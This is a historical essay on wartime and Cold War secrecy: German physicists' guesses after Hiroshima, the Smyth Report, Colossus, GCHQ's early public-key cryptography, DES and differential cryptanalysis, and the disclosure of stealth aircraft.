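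Heisenberg did not believe it. According to the excerpts in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics*, he asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When told it had not, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American amateur was bluffing. At nine o'clock the group heard the official announcement, which described the enormous workforce, and accepted that the news was true. The British record of that night and the next day, published online by GHDI as *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, includes the group's guesses about how the Americans had done it and who might follow.

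| Question | Their answers on 6 August | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| How had the Americans separated uranium-235? | Diffusion, huge numbers of mass spectrographs, or a photochemical process | Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, which works like a mass spectrograph |
| Could they have used a reactor to make the explosive? | Possible, but probably not | Not for Hiroshima, but the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from Hanford |
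| How much uranium-235 did a bomb need? | About a ton, by Heisenberg's calculation | Tens of kilograms |
| How soon could the Soviets build one? | Not within ten years | Four years |

So in one evening they named both of the main methods and a wrong one, but could not choose among the three. This supports Smyth and Tolman's view that competent scientists could guess the outline. But these men had thought about the problem for years, and the published report would have shown them which two of their guesses were right.

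Heisenberg's error about how much uranium a bomb needs shows how the news helped him. He explained his reasoning to Hahn that night. For a large explosion, about 10²⁴ nuclei must split. Each one releases two neutrons, which split two more nuclei, so the number doubles about 80 times. A neutron travels about six centimeters between collisions, in a random direction each time, so after 80 steps it will typically be 6 × √80, or about 54 centimeters, from where it started. He concluded that the lump of uranium needed that radius. He put its weight at about a ton, but Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would be 13 tons.

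Both the method and the arithmetic were wrong. A bomb can let many neutrons escape as long as enough of them stay inside to keep the reaction growing, so a much smaller lump is enough. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a proper calculation, which produced a radius of 6.2 centimeters, or about 19 kilograms of uranium.

Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done this calculation during the war. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, disagree with the harsher verdicts on him. They show that he could have derived the correct formula from his own report to the German army in the winter of 1939–40, and they think he gave Hahn the crude version because Hahn was a chemist. Hahn remembered Heisenberg once mentioning 50 kilograms.

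On either account, Heisenberg needed little new physics in August 1945. He had had most of the pieces for five years, and he put them together about a week after learning that somebody had built a bomb an aircraft could carry. The newspapers he read that week may have helped, but the news of the bomb mainly gave him a reason to do the calculation.

### What Hiroshima gave away

Smyth thought his book mattered little compared with the bombing of Hiroshima, which he called "the great disclosure." By 1940, he wrote, physicists everywhere knew the basic principles of fission and of all the separation methods the Americans later used, and some even expected reactors to make plutonium. Until 6 August 1945, they did not know whether a practical weapon was possible. After that, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could build one, given time.

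This repeats Norbert Wiener's argument about feasibility, and it comes from the man with the best reason to defend publication. Farm Hall and the Soviet case both support it, and they also show that a feasibility signal works only if the rival believes it. About a year before Hiroshima, a German Foreign Office official asked Heisenberg about a supposed American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Heisenberg replied with complete conviction that it was impossible. Likewise, the spies' reports moved Stalin much less than Hiroshima did.

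The announcement of the bomb's cost and workforce gave rivals more information than the bare fact that a bomb could be built. Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge admired the Americans for risking so many millions, and thought that if Germany had spent a fortune and failed, all its physicists would have had their heads cut off. After Hiroshima, a scientist who asked for such a sum could point to a working bomb. The same figures might well have discouraged a small country, though.

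Smyth also cited the hydrogen bomb as evidence. A review published by the Federation of American Scientists quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets but that with the hydrogen bomb "we have a real secret to protect." The United States never released official information on how to make a hydrogen bomb, Smyth wrote, yet the Soviet Union succeeded very quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the American hydrogen bomb tests themselves showed that such a weapon was feasible.

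### The Russian edition

The Soviet government had typeset a Russian translation of the report by mid-November 1945 and published it on 30 January 1946. It printed about 30,000 copies. Many of the scientists and engineers working on the Soviet bomb received copies and consulted them when they ran into difficulties.

The report's wide circulation probably mattered more than any single fact in it. Kurchatov had to hide the better information he got from spies from most of his staff, but he could hand the Smyth Report to anyone. One copy reached a labor camp, where the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights. He later recalled lecturing on it to a science club in a Moscow prison cell. Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, a biologist who had spent a year in prison and knew nothing about the atomic bomb, filled in parts that Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood. If Solzhenitsyn's memory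 is accurate, this is another small piece of evidence that the deduction rule worked.

The censors' worst mistake concerned one sentence about reactor poisoning. When uranium splits in a reactor, some of the elements it leaves behind absorb neutrons that the chain reaction needs. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen poisoning effect, caused by xenon, "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (reactors). Groves considered this a borderline secret, and he changed his mind about including it and removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September.

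In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. The translators claimed to have followed the Princeton edition, but they included, word for word, the sentence missing from it. Somebody in Moscow had compared the two versions and could see from the deletion which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. Kramish concluded that the Soviets had certainly learned about the problem. The censorship was also inconsistent, since the British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 both kept the sentence.

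In 1962 Smyth still listed xenon among the major secrets that his book had not disclosed. The book did not name the element or give the size of the effect, but it did reveal that an unexpected poison had almost ruined the American reactors. That alone would help an engineer planning a reactor a good deal, because he could look for the poison and design the reactor with some power to spare.

### Was publication a mistake?

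Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Dwight Eisenhower, as president-elect in late 1952, thought it had given away too much, including the exact locations of the plants. The complaint about the locations was weak, because so many people had gone to work at the plants that the government could hardly have kept their locations secret for long.

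Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French bomb, made a better case against the report, although he ended up in favor of it. He thought the details it gave were invaluable to any country starting out, because nothing helps more in a wide field of research than knowing beforehand which approaches can succeed. The Americans had spent heavily on several routes at once because they could not tell which would work, whereas a poorer country that had read Smyth could choose one. Groves had released the overview and kept the details of each method secret, but critics at the time objected that anyone with the overview would work out the details along the way.

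Yet Goldschmidt, like Chadwick, thought publication was wise on balance, because saying nothing would have left the public hungry for information and led to leaks. No one can count the leaks Groves prevented. Smyth believed events had proved the policy right, and lost any remaining doubt when he learned how much the spies had told Moscow.

The spies are a good answer to Strauss only for the Soviet Union, and Smyth's claim that a delay of a year or two would hardly have mattered was easier to make in 1962 than in 1949. His argument about American politics was stronger. Congress spent much of the following year arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and chose a civilian commission. Smyth doubted that this debate could have happened if people had known less.

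Voters did not need to know that gaseous diffusion had worked to take part in that debate. A shorter book that covered the physics and the politics but left out the survey of methods would have served them almost as well and told rivals less. Groves objected that newspapers would soon have found out which methods had succeeded, and he had reason to doubt that so large a project could hide its main processes for long. The survey probably saved rivals months rather than years, because the steps that took years were building the plants and solving the practical problems that Smyth had left out.

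## Colossus, public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis: secret discoveries made again by outsiders

After August 1945, every physicist working on an atomic bomb knew that somebody had already built one. But Britain and the United States kept secret three other advances in electronics and cryptography, and outsiders made them again without knowing that anyone had done so before. The dates of the discoveries show how long a lead the original holders had.

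### Colossus

From 1941 the German high command protected its most important radio messages with a teleprinter cipher machine that the British called Tunny. A teleprinter represents each letter as five binary digits. Tunny's wheels generated a second stream of letters, the key, and added it to the message digit by digit, giving 0 where two digits matched and 1 where they differed. The receiving machine restored the message by adding the same key again.

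In November 1942 William Tutte, a mathematician at Bletchley Park, found a way to work out where the wheels had started. Some of them occasionally stood still, which left a slight statistical pattern. A codebreaker could compare the message with the output of the first two wheels in each of their 1,271 possible starting positions, and count how often the two agreed. The position with the highest count was probably the right one. A message of several thousand letters required far too much counting to do by hand.

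Thomas Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, designed Colossus to do it. The machine read the message from a loop of paper tape and generated the wheel patterns electronically, using about 1,500 vacuum tubes. It completed its first trial runs on 8 December 1943, and ten machines were working by April 1945 (Copeland, 2004, *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators*).

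After the war the British broke up most of the Colossus machines, and Flowers burned the documents in a furnace at his laboratory. When the Americans showed their own electronic machine, ENIAC, to the press in February 1946, the *New York Times* put it on the front page, but the people who had built Colossus kept their work secret for thirty years.

The computer scientist Brian Randell brought Colossus to public attention. He was collecting documents on early computers when a colleague asked why Alan Turing was missing from his list, as Randell (2023) recalls. He wrote to people who had worked with Turing during the war, and some replied in very guarded terms (Ward, 2013, *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*). He also wrote to the prime minister, and the government eventually released photographs with short captions. In 1976 he told a meeting of computer pioneers at Los Alamos about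 the machine.

### Did secrecy cost Britain a lead in computing?

The philosopher Jack Copeland has suggested that if Britain had built a research center around the Colossus machines, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier. In *Colossus and Programmability* (2018), Haigh and Priestley examined the declassified documents and concluded that Colossus was not a computer. It did no arithmetic except counting. Its operators could use plugs and switches to change what it counted, but not the order of its steps.

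Other engineers could have learned from Colossus that a machine with more than a thousand vacuum tubes could work reliably, which most of them doubted. They learned it instead from ENIAC, which had many more tubes and was announced in February 1946. Britain could hardly have announced Colossus before Germany surrendered in May 1945, so its postwar secrecy delayed this lesson by about nine months.

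People who had seen Colossus also took their experience into later computing work. Max Newman, who had run the section that used it, set up a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester. In June 1948 the laboratory ran the first electronic computer to store its program in its own memory. Turing's 1945 computer design led to a commercial machine that stayed in use until about 1970. A third group, at Cambridge, finished the first practical stored-program computer in 1949. Britain was therefore ahead of the United States in stored-program computers several years after it had hidden Colossus.

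Haigh and Priestley found that Flowers had little interest in building computers, though secrecy is often said to have kept him from it. He wanted to make electronic telephone exchanges, and he went on to make them.

The historian Marie Hicks blames Britain's loss of its computing lead on the pushing of women out of the industry after the war, according to a summary on the website of Cadence, a chip-design software company. Whether or not she is right, a later cause fits the timing better than secrecy does, because Britain still had a lead in 1949.

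Secrecy did more harm to the history of computing. Randell had to write without documents, and Flowers misremembered several points in the account he published in 1983. The lack of documents also let stories spread, including one that Flowers had paid for the first Colossus himself because Bletchley's managers did not believe in it. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) shows that the managers supported the work, and that Churchill's chief military adviser had ordered the Post Office to help in February 1943. In a message reproduced in *Colossus and the lone genius* (2020), Randell welcomed their corrections to his account.

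### The key-distribution problem

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. They could not send the key over the line they were trying to protect, so somebody had to carry it. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes how banks sent vetted riders across the country with padlocked briefcases and the US government shipped tons of keys around the world. The number of keys also grew faster than the number of users. A network of 1,000 users needs 499,500 keys if each pair has its own.

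James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ that protected the British government's own communications. Like everybody else, he thought two people had to share a secret before they could communicate securely, because otherwise an eavesdropper could read anything the receiver could. He changed his mind after finding a 1944 American report on secret telephone calls. Its unknown author proposed that the listener add noise to the line while the other person spoke. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the listener could subtract it because they had made it. The method required no shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption.

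Ellis wondered whether this could work for written messages, and one night in bed he thought of a proof that it could. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) starts from the fact that a big enough look-up table can do anything a cipher machine does. Ellis imagined three tables that anyone, including the eavesdropper, could own.

1. The receiver picks a random number, *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*.
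2. The sender goes to column *x* of the second table, looks up the message, *p*, and sends the result, *z*.
3. The receiver looks up *k* and *z* together in the third table, whose entries are arranged to give back *p*.

The first two tables list their entries in random order, so an eavesdropper who has seen *x* and *z* can only try the possibilities one at a time. If the numbers are 100 binary digits long, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities to try, but the second and third tables would need more entries than there are atoms in the Earth. Ellis had shown that what he called non-secret encryption was possible in principle, but he needed a formula to replace the tables. He was weak in number theory, and for almost four years nobody at GCHQ could find such a formula.

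### Cocks's method, with small numbers

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory. Within six weeks his mentor mentioned Ellis's problem to him, and he solved it at home that evening. He said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it had helped not to know how many people had already failed. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes the method in about a page. "Mod" means the remainder after division, so 17 mod 5 is 2.

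1. The receiver picks two prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, such that *P* does not divide *Q* − 1 and *Q* does not divide *P* − 1. The receiver keeps them secret and sends out their product, *N*.
2. The sender writes the message as numbers smaller than *N*. To send the number *C*, the sender calculates *D* = *C*^*N* mod *N* and transmits *D*.
3. The receiver finds a number *P*′ for which *P* × *P*′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *Q* − 1, and a number *Q*′ for which *Q* × *Q*′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *P* − 1.
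4. The receiver calculates *D*^*P*′ mod *Q* and *D*^*Q*′ mod *P*. These are the remainders that *C* leaves when divided by *Q* and by *P*, and only one number below *N* has both.

Let *P* be 5 and *Q* be 7, so *N* is 35. To send the number 3, the sender divides 3^35 by 35 and transmits the remainder, 12. The receiver needs *P*′ = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves 1 when divided by 6, and *Q*′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 leaves 1 when divided by 4. Then 12^5 mod 7 is 3 and 12^3 mod 5 is 3. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by either 7 or 5 is 3, the original message.

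The method works because the remainders of successive powers, when divided by a prime *Q*, repeat in a cycle whose length divides *Q* − 1. The sender and receiver together raise 3 to the power 35 × 5 = 175. Since 175 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6, the result mod 7 is 3. The same argument works mod 5.

An eavesdropper sees 35 and 12 but needs 5 and 7 to decrypt the message. Anyone can factor 35, but it is extremely hard to recover two very large primes from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published in 1977, uses the same idea, but lets the receiver choose the power that the sender uses, whereas Cocks always used *N*.

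Cocks's childhood friend Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different method. In Williamson (1974), *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, a message crosses between sender and receiver three times, as if the sender locked a box, the receiver added a second lock, the sender took off the first and the receiver took off the second. He later simplified this into a way for two people to create a key together. For example, both know the numbers 3 and 7. One secretly picks 2 and sends 3^2 mod 7, which is 2. The other secretly picks 5 and sends 3^5 mod 7, which is 5. The first then calculates 5^2 mod 7 and the second 2^5 mod 7. Both get 4, the key, which neither of them has sent.

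Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976. That November they published the same key exchange that Williamson had written up only in August, although Ellis says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

### Why GCHQ neither used nor published it

Cocks says that GCHQ seriously considered using his method and correctly decided that it was too expensive. The point was to save money on keys, but the computers of the day would have needed special hardware and still been slow. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 binary digits of key. He thought special hardware could make this fast enough for telegraph messages, so cost did not completely rule out the method.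 But he had come to doubt the whole theory because nobody could prove that the method was secure.

*Going to War over Prime Numbers*, a 1999 article by the journalist Duncan Campbell, emphasizes this doubt. Williamson admitted that he did not know enough number theory or complexity theory (the study of how hard calculations are), and secrecy stopped him from asking the people who did. Academics could not prove RSA secure either, but they could consult anyone in the world, and hundreds of them could try to break it and report that they had failed.

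Ellis explained GCHQ's silence by contrasting cryptographers with most scientists, who want to publish first. He wrote that "the fullest value of cryptography is realised by minimising the information available" to adversaries. Cryptographers therefore worked in closed communities and disclosed old secrets only for historical accuracy, once they were no longer useful.

The Americans had similar reasons. GCHQ had shared its work with the NSA, and in October 1976 an NSA official wrote a memorandum titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret", according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the NSA. Three years later an NSA mathematician worried that better commercial products would make intercepted messages harder to read, and that the rest of the world was learning ideas the agency believed only it had known. In July 1976 Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little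 idea how to make their concept work, but about a month later they made it work.

After 1977 GCHQ was protecting only the fact that it had been first, and that began to leak. Diffie heard a director of the NSA claim the invention for his agency, and in 1982 he persuaded Ellis to meet him in a Cheltenham pub. When Diffie asked how he had invented non-secret encryption, Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" GCHQ planned to tell the story in 1987 but became cautious after Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*. In 1997 Cocks was due to speak at a public conference on a new idea in public-key cryptography. His employers expected people to ask whether he had worked on the early versions, so they decided to declassify the papers. Ellis died a few weeks before the release.

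At first GCHQ released only retyped copies on its website. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that historians could not tell whether anyone had altered them. The 1976 NSA memorandum largely settles this doubt, because it describes Williamson's 1974 paper. GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016), also announced the release of facsimiles of Ellis's two original papers in *Front doors and strong locks*.

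### Did GCHQ miss the significance?

In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier accepted that GCHQ had the mathematics first but argued that it never understood what it had. In his view, the British did not see their invention as a solution to key management, because armies distribute keys down the chain of command and soldiers have no need to talk securely to strangers. He added that the British did not think of digital signatures, which let the holder of a private key mark a message so that anyone can check who sent it.

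He was wrong about key management. Ellis's 1970 paper opens with the difficulty of sending large amounts of secret information alongside the messages, and calls setting keys remotely a "very profitable use" for his idea. Cocks told G-Research in *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the military was putting encryption devices into ever lower levels of command, and that the rising cost of handling their keys led Ellis to the idea.

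Schneier was right about signatures. Neither Cocks nor Williamson mentions them in the released papers, and Ellis does not claim them in his history. Cocks's method could have produced signatures by applying the receiver's secret numbers first and the public one afterward, but there is no sign that anyone at GCHQ noticed this.

Contrary to Schneier's explanation, the military did have a use for digital signatures. Under an arms control treaty, each side needs to trust data from instruments buried on the other's territory, and a signature shows that nobody has tampered with the data. One of the leading American designers of these monitoring systems told Campbell that he first heard of the idea from *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986 RSA was running in American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

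Cocks admits that he did not foresee how important his method would become, since in 1973 hardly anyone but governments used cryptography. GCHQ understood the problem it had set out to solve but missed uses that outsiders soon found.

### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the algorithm in full, but IBM and the NSA, which had advised on it, did not explain the reasons for its design.

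DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits each block in half and puts it through sixteen rounds. In each round it combines one half with part of the key and feeds the result into eight small tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

An attacker who follows one message through these rounds soon loses track of its value, because the unknown key affects every round. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows the difference between two messages. Suppose part of one message is 0110 and the same part of another is 0011. They differ in the second and fourth digits. If DES combines both with the key digits 1010, it gets 1100 and 1001, which still differ in the second and fourth digits because the key changes both messages in the same way.

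The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. In the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. If the box spread these evenly over the sixteen possible output differences, each would come up twice, but one comes up eight times. An attacker can string together likely differences from round to round and encrypt many pairs of chosen messages under the target's key. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, it probably followed the predicted path, which reveals something about the key.

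Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The team designed the S-boxes so that no output difference could occur more than eight times in 32, and wired the rounds together so that any path had to pass through many S-boxes. By his figures, a path through twelve rounds involves about nineteen of them. With at most a one-in-four chance at each of nineteen S-boxes, the whole path has a probability of less than one in 270 billion.

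IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the reasons for the design of DES would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, began working on the same idea in 1988 and published it from 1990 onward. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes an attack that needs about 140 trillion chosen messages to break the full cipher, too many to be practical. But the method broke a version of DES cut down to eight rounds in two minutes on a personal computer, and almost any change to the structure of DES made the cipher much weaker.

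The designers' secret knowledge protected the users of DES, but keeping it secret added no protection, since the attack would have been just as impractical if everyone had known about it. Designers elsewhere were worse off. In the 1980s, Japanese cryptographers introduced a cipher called FEAL and described it as better than DES in several respects. After researchers broke the four-round version, the Japanese replaced it with an eight-round version, which differential attacks also broke. Anyone who had relied on FEAL was exposed to whoever already knew the technique. Biham and Shamir also broke weakened versions of several other ciphers, including Lucifer, IBM's forerunner of DES.

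The silence also strengthened many people's suspicion that the unexplained S-boxes hid a trapdoor that let the NSA read DES messages. Coppersmith wrote partly to refute this and had a personal stake in the design, but his criteria can be checked against the published tables, and Biham and Shamir had independently found that the S-boxes were unusually strong. His account does not address the separate complaint that the key was too short. Diffie and Hellman had estimated in the 1970s that a machine costing $20 million could try every DES key in about a day.

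### How long the secrets lasted

| Advance | Secret version | Open version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale digital electronics | Colossus, December 1943 | ENIAC, shown February 1946 | 2 years 2 months |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | RSA, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
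| Key exchange | Williamson, first version January 1974, final form August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months, or 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The first row is the loosest comparison because ENIAC did a different job from Colossus. For key exchange, the lag depends on whether one counts from Williamson's first scheme or from the one that Diffie and Hellman matched.

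Outsiders took up the problem of public-key cryptography later than GCHQ but solved it much faster. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while academics took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. Cocks needed only an evening once he had heard the problem, so GCHQ might have had its answer in 1970 if it had been able to consult every number theorist in Britain.

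Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret so long partly because the designers of DES, the cipher outsiders studied most, had built it to resist this attack. People examining DES therefore had little chance of noticing that the technique worked. Biham and Shamir say that FEAL, a weaker cipher, prompted the first version of their attack.

The IBM team may also have known more than it has disclosed. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to say.

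## Stealth aircraft: secrecy against deterrence and oversight

IBM and the NSA published their cipher but hid the reasons for its design. The Pentagon did much the same with stealth aircraft, which are built to be hard to detect by radar. From 1980 it admitted that it could make them but would not explain how.

By the early 1970s, radar had given air defenses the advantage over aircraft. Soviet-made missiles shot down many American planes over Vietnam and many Israeli ones in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. American pilots coped by jamming enemy radars or by flying low, where echoes from the ground hid them, but the Soviets were building radars that could overcome both. In 1974 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force began a program to make aircraft that returned almost no radar echo.

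### The fourth-root law

An aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, measures how strong an echo it returns, expressed as an area. A radar's pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches the aircraft falls with the square of the distance, *R*. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, so its strength at the radar is proportional to σ ÷ *R*⁴. If the radar needs an echo of a certain strength to notice anything, the greatest distance at which it can detect the aircraft is

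R = k × σ^(1/4)

where *k* depends on the radar. DARPA and the Air Force wanted to cut this distance by a factor of ten, so they had to cut the cross-section by a factor of ten thousand. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, points out that an aircraft shrunk by that much would be the size of a gnat. The engineers had to get the same effect from a plane of normal size.

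The U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation* gives the example of a radar that detects a target with a radar cross-section of one square meter at about 472 kilometers. Halving the cross-section shortens that range only to 397 kilometers, so modest reductions did little for pilots. Reducing it ten-thousandfold shortens the range to 47 kilometers. Range depends on transmitting power in the same way, so a defender would need ten thousand times as much power to regain the lost distance.

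### A theory from Moscow

Engineers can reduce an aircraft's echo with materials that absorb radar waves, but its shape matters more. Tilted surfaces reflect most of the energy away from the radar. The edges of the wings and body still scatter some of it back, and the existing theory did not predict this well.

Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to calculate how an object reflects radar. His *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962), published openly in Moscow, added the effect of electric currents near the object's edges to the ordinary reflection from its surfaces. The US Air Force translated it in 1971 as part of a routine effort to follow Soviet science, and approved the translation for public release.

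Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that designed secret aircraft, recalled a colleague, Denys Overholser, bringing him Ufimtsev's paper. Rich called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology" (Richelson, 2013). Westwick thinks Lockheed's rival, Northrop, recognized the paper's importance more clearly. Northrop's early work was unclassified, and the Air Force made it available to Lockheed, according to *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026).

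The Soviet military showed no interest, even after Ufimtsev's institute tried applying his theory to airplanes. In 1984 the CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* judged that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as Americans did but had worse practical results. The American lead therefore came from engineering. Lockheed and Northrop had computer programs that calculated the radar echo of a whole aircraft, and test ranges sensitive enough to check those calculations. They also had electronic flight controls that could keep an awkwardly shaped plane stable.

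### Hiding what the trade press had reported

The program began at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. It became a special access program, with much tighter controls, in 1976 according to Westwick and in 1977 according to a congressional inquiry. The dates may refer to different steps. Lockheed received its contract to build two prototypes, code-named Have Blue, in April 1976. In the summer of 1977 the Pentagon concluded that the technology would work on many kinds of aircraft, raised spending on it tenfold and classified the program's existence.

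The United States could no longer hide its stealth aircraft program from the Soviet Union after June 1975, when the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the government was paying Lockheed, Northrop and a third company to design a combat aircraft that could escape detection by radar. The Soviets read the American trade press closely, so they learned of the work within a year of the first studies. The government had more success hiding the program's existence from the American public and Congress. In 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article from unclassified sources, then held it back at the Pentagon's request.

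### The announcement of August 1980

On 22 August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told reporters that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept. He blamed the disclosure on leaks to a magazine, a newspaper and a television network over the previous two weeks. William Perry, his head of research, then said that the techniques, how well each one worked, and the characteristics, spending and schedules of particular aircraft would stay secret. The transcript is in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980).

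Brown later told Congress that he had also considered refusing to comment or discrediting the story. He thought that refusing to comment would amount to confirmation and set reporters competing for more details. He rejected discrediting the story because it meant deceiving the public and the Soviet embassy regarded the publications as authoritative anyway. He hoped that confirming the program's existence would create a "firebreak" around the technical details.

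Many people suspected another motive. President Carter was running for reelection against Ronald Reagan, who attacked him for canceling the B-1 bomber in 1977. The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), the report of a subcommittee chaired by a member of Carter's own party, concluded that the administration had held the press conference to look good in an election year. The subcommittee's best evidence came from Schemmer. Four days before the press conference, Perry had given him information and urged him to publish it by 21 August, although Schemmer thought this irresponsible.

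The subcommittee could not establish who was responsible for the original leaks. Elmo Zumwalt, a retired head of the navy, testified that officials had told him President Carter had ordered them to create an excuse for the announcement. Carter denied it.

The program was becoming harder for Brown and Perry to keep secret. Annual spending was perhaps a hundred times what it had been at the start, and more people in Congress and industry had to know why. Mahnken adds that the first operational aircraft was about two years from deployment and would soon need budgets that were hard to hide. These pressures would probably have made the program's existence public within a year or so, as Perry had warned Brown before the August leaks. But the election better explains why the press conference took place in August.

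General Richard Ellis, whose command would have flown any stealth bomber, argued that years of advance warning would "sound the death knell of that system." The subcommittee agreed that official confirmation helped the Soviets more than rumors did, because it let them decide with confidence where to spend money on defenses. The confirmation showed that stealth was feasible, as Hiroshima had shown for the atomic bomb, but it was weaker evidence because nobody had yet seen the aircraft in combat.

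The announcement may also have helped deter adversaries, which a secret program could not do. When a reporter asked what difference the technology made if the government had not decided to build a bomber with it, Brown replied, "The potential already has the effect." George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said "there's no deterrence in a black program."

Yet the Reagan administration kept its first stealth aircraft secret for years. The F-117, a small attack plane made of flat panels, first flew on 18 June 1981 and became operational on 26 October 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet*. The Air Force based it at a new $200 million airfield in the Nevada desert. The United States did not tell even Britain about the plane until late 1985. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal it. His decision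 fits the timing model, under which a fragile capability should be held back when the target is modest.

The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on 10 November 1988, five years after its deployment. Reagan had accused Carter of exploiting stealth in the 1980 campaign, and his administration waited until two days after the 1988 presidential election to disclose the aircraft. Until then, any deterrence came from rumor and from the general announcement about stealth in 1980.

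### What the Soviets could learn

Published rumors put the radar cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's stealth bomber, anywhere from 0.000001 to 5 square meters. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so the Air Force Academy's radar would detect an aircraft with the smallest rumored cross-section at about 15 kilometers and one with the largest at about 700. Estimates that far apart were of little use to Soviet planners, and the CIA did not entirely mind the leaks.

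The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a CIA memo from August 1988 that traced 40 percent of the press references in Soviet writing on stealth to one journalist, Bill Sweetman. The Soviets also had spies. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes, an electronics company, had sold them information on the B-2's radar, and in 1984 it arrested a Northrop engineer for trying to sell them secrets about the bomber.

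American intelligence also knew a good deal about Soviet defenses. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, spied for the CIA from 1977 to 1985. Drawing partly on such sources, American analysts estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade. The network was enormous and expensive, and the Soviets took about ten years to develop a new system.

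Soviet military theorists were ahead of the Americans in working out the implications of stealth. They predicted that stealth and precision bombs together would revolutionize warfare, and American analysts who read them came to take the idea more seriously. Mahnken reports that after the F-117's deployment the Soviet air defense budget grew by 8 percent a year. American strategists wanted this, since money spent on defending Soviet airspace could not buy tanks or missiles. It is uncertain how much of the increase was due to stealth, because Moscow also had to prepare for cruise missiles and a revived B-1, both of which the United States was developing openly.

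### What secrecy cost and what it bought

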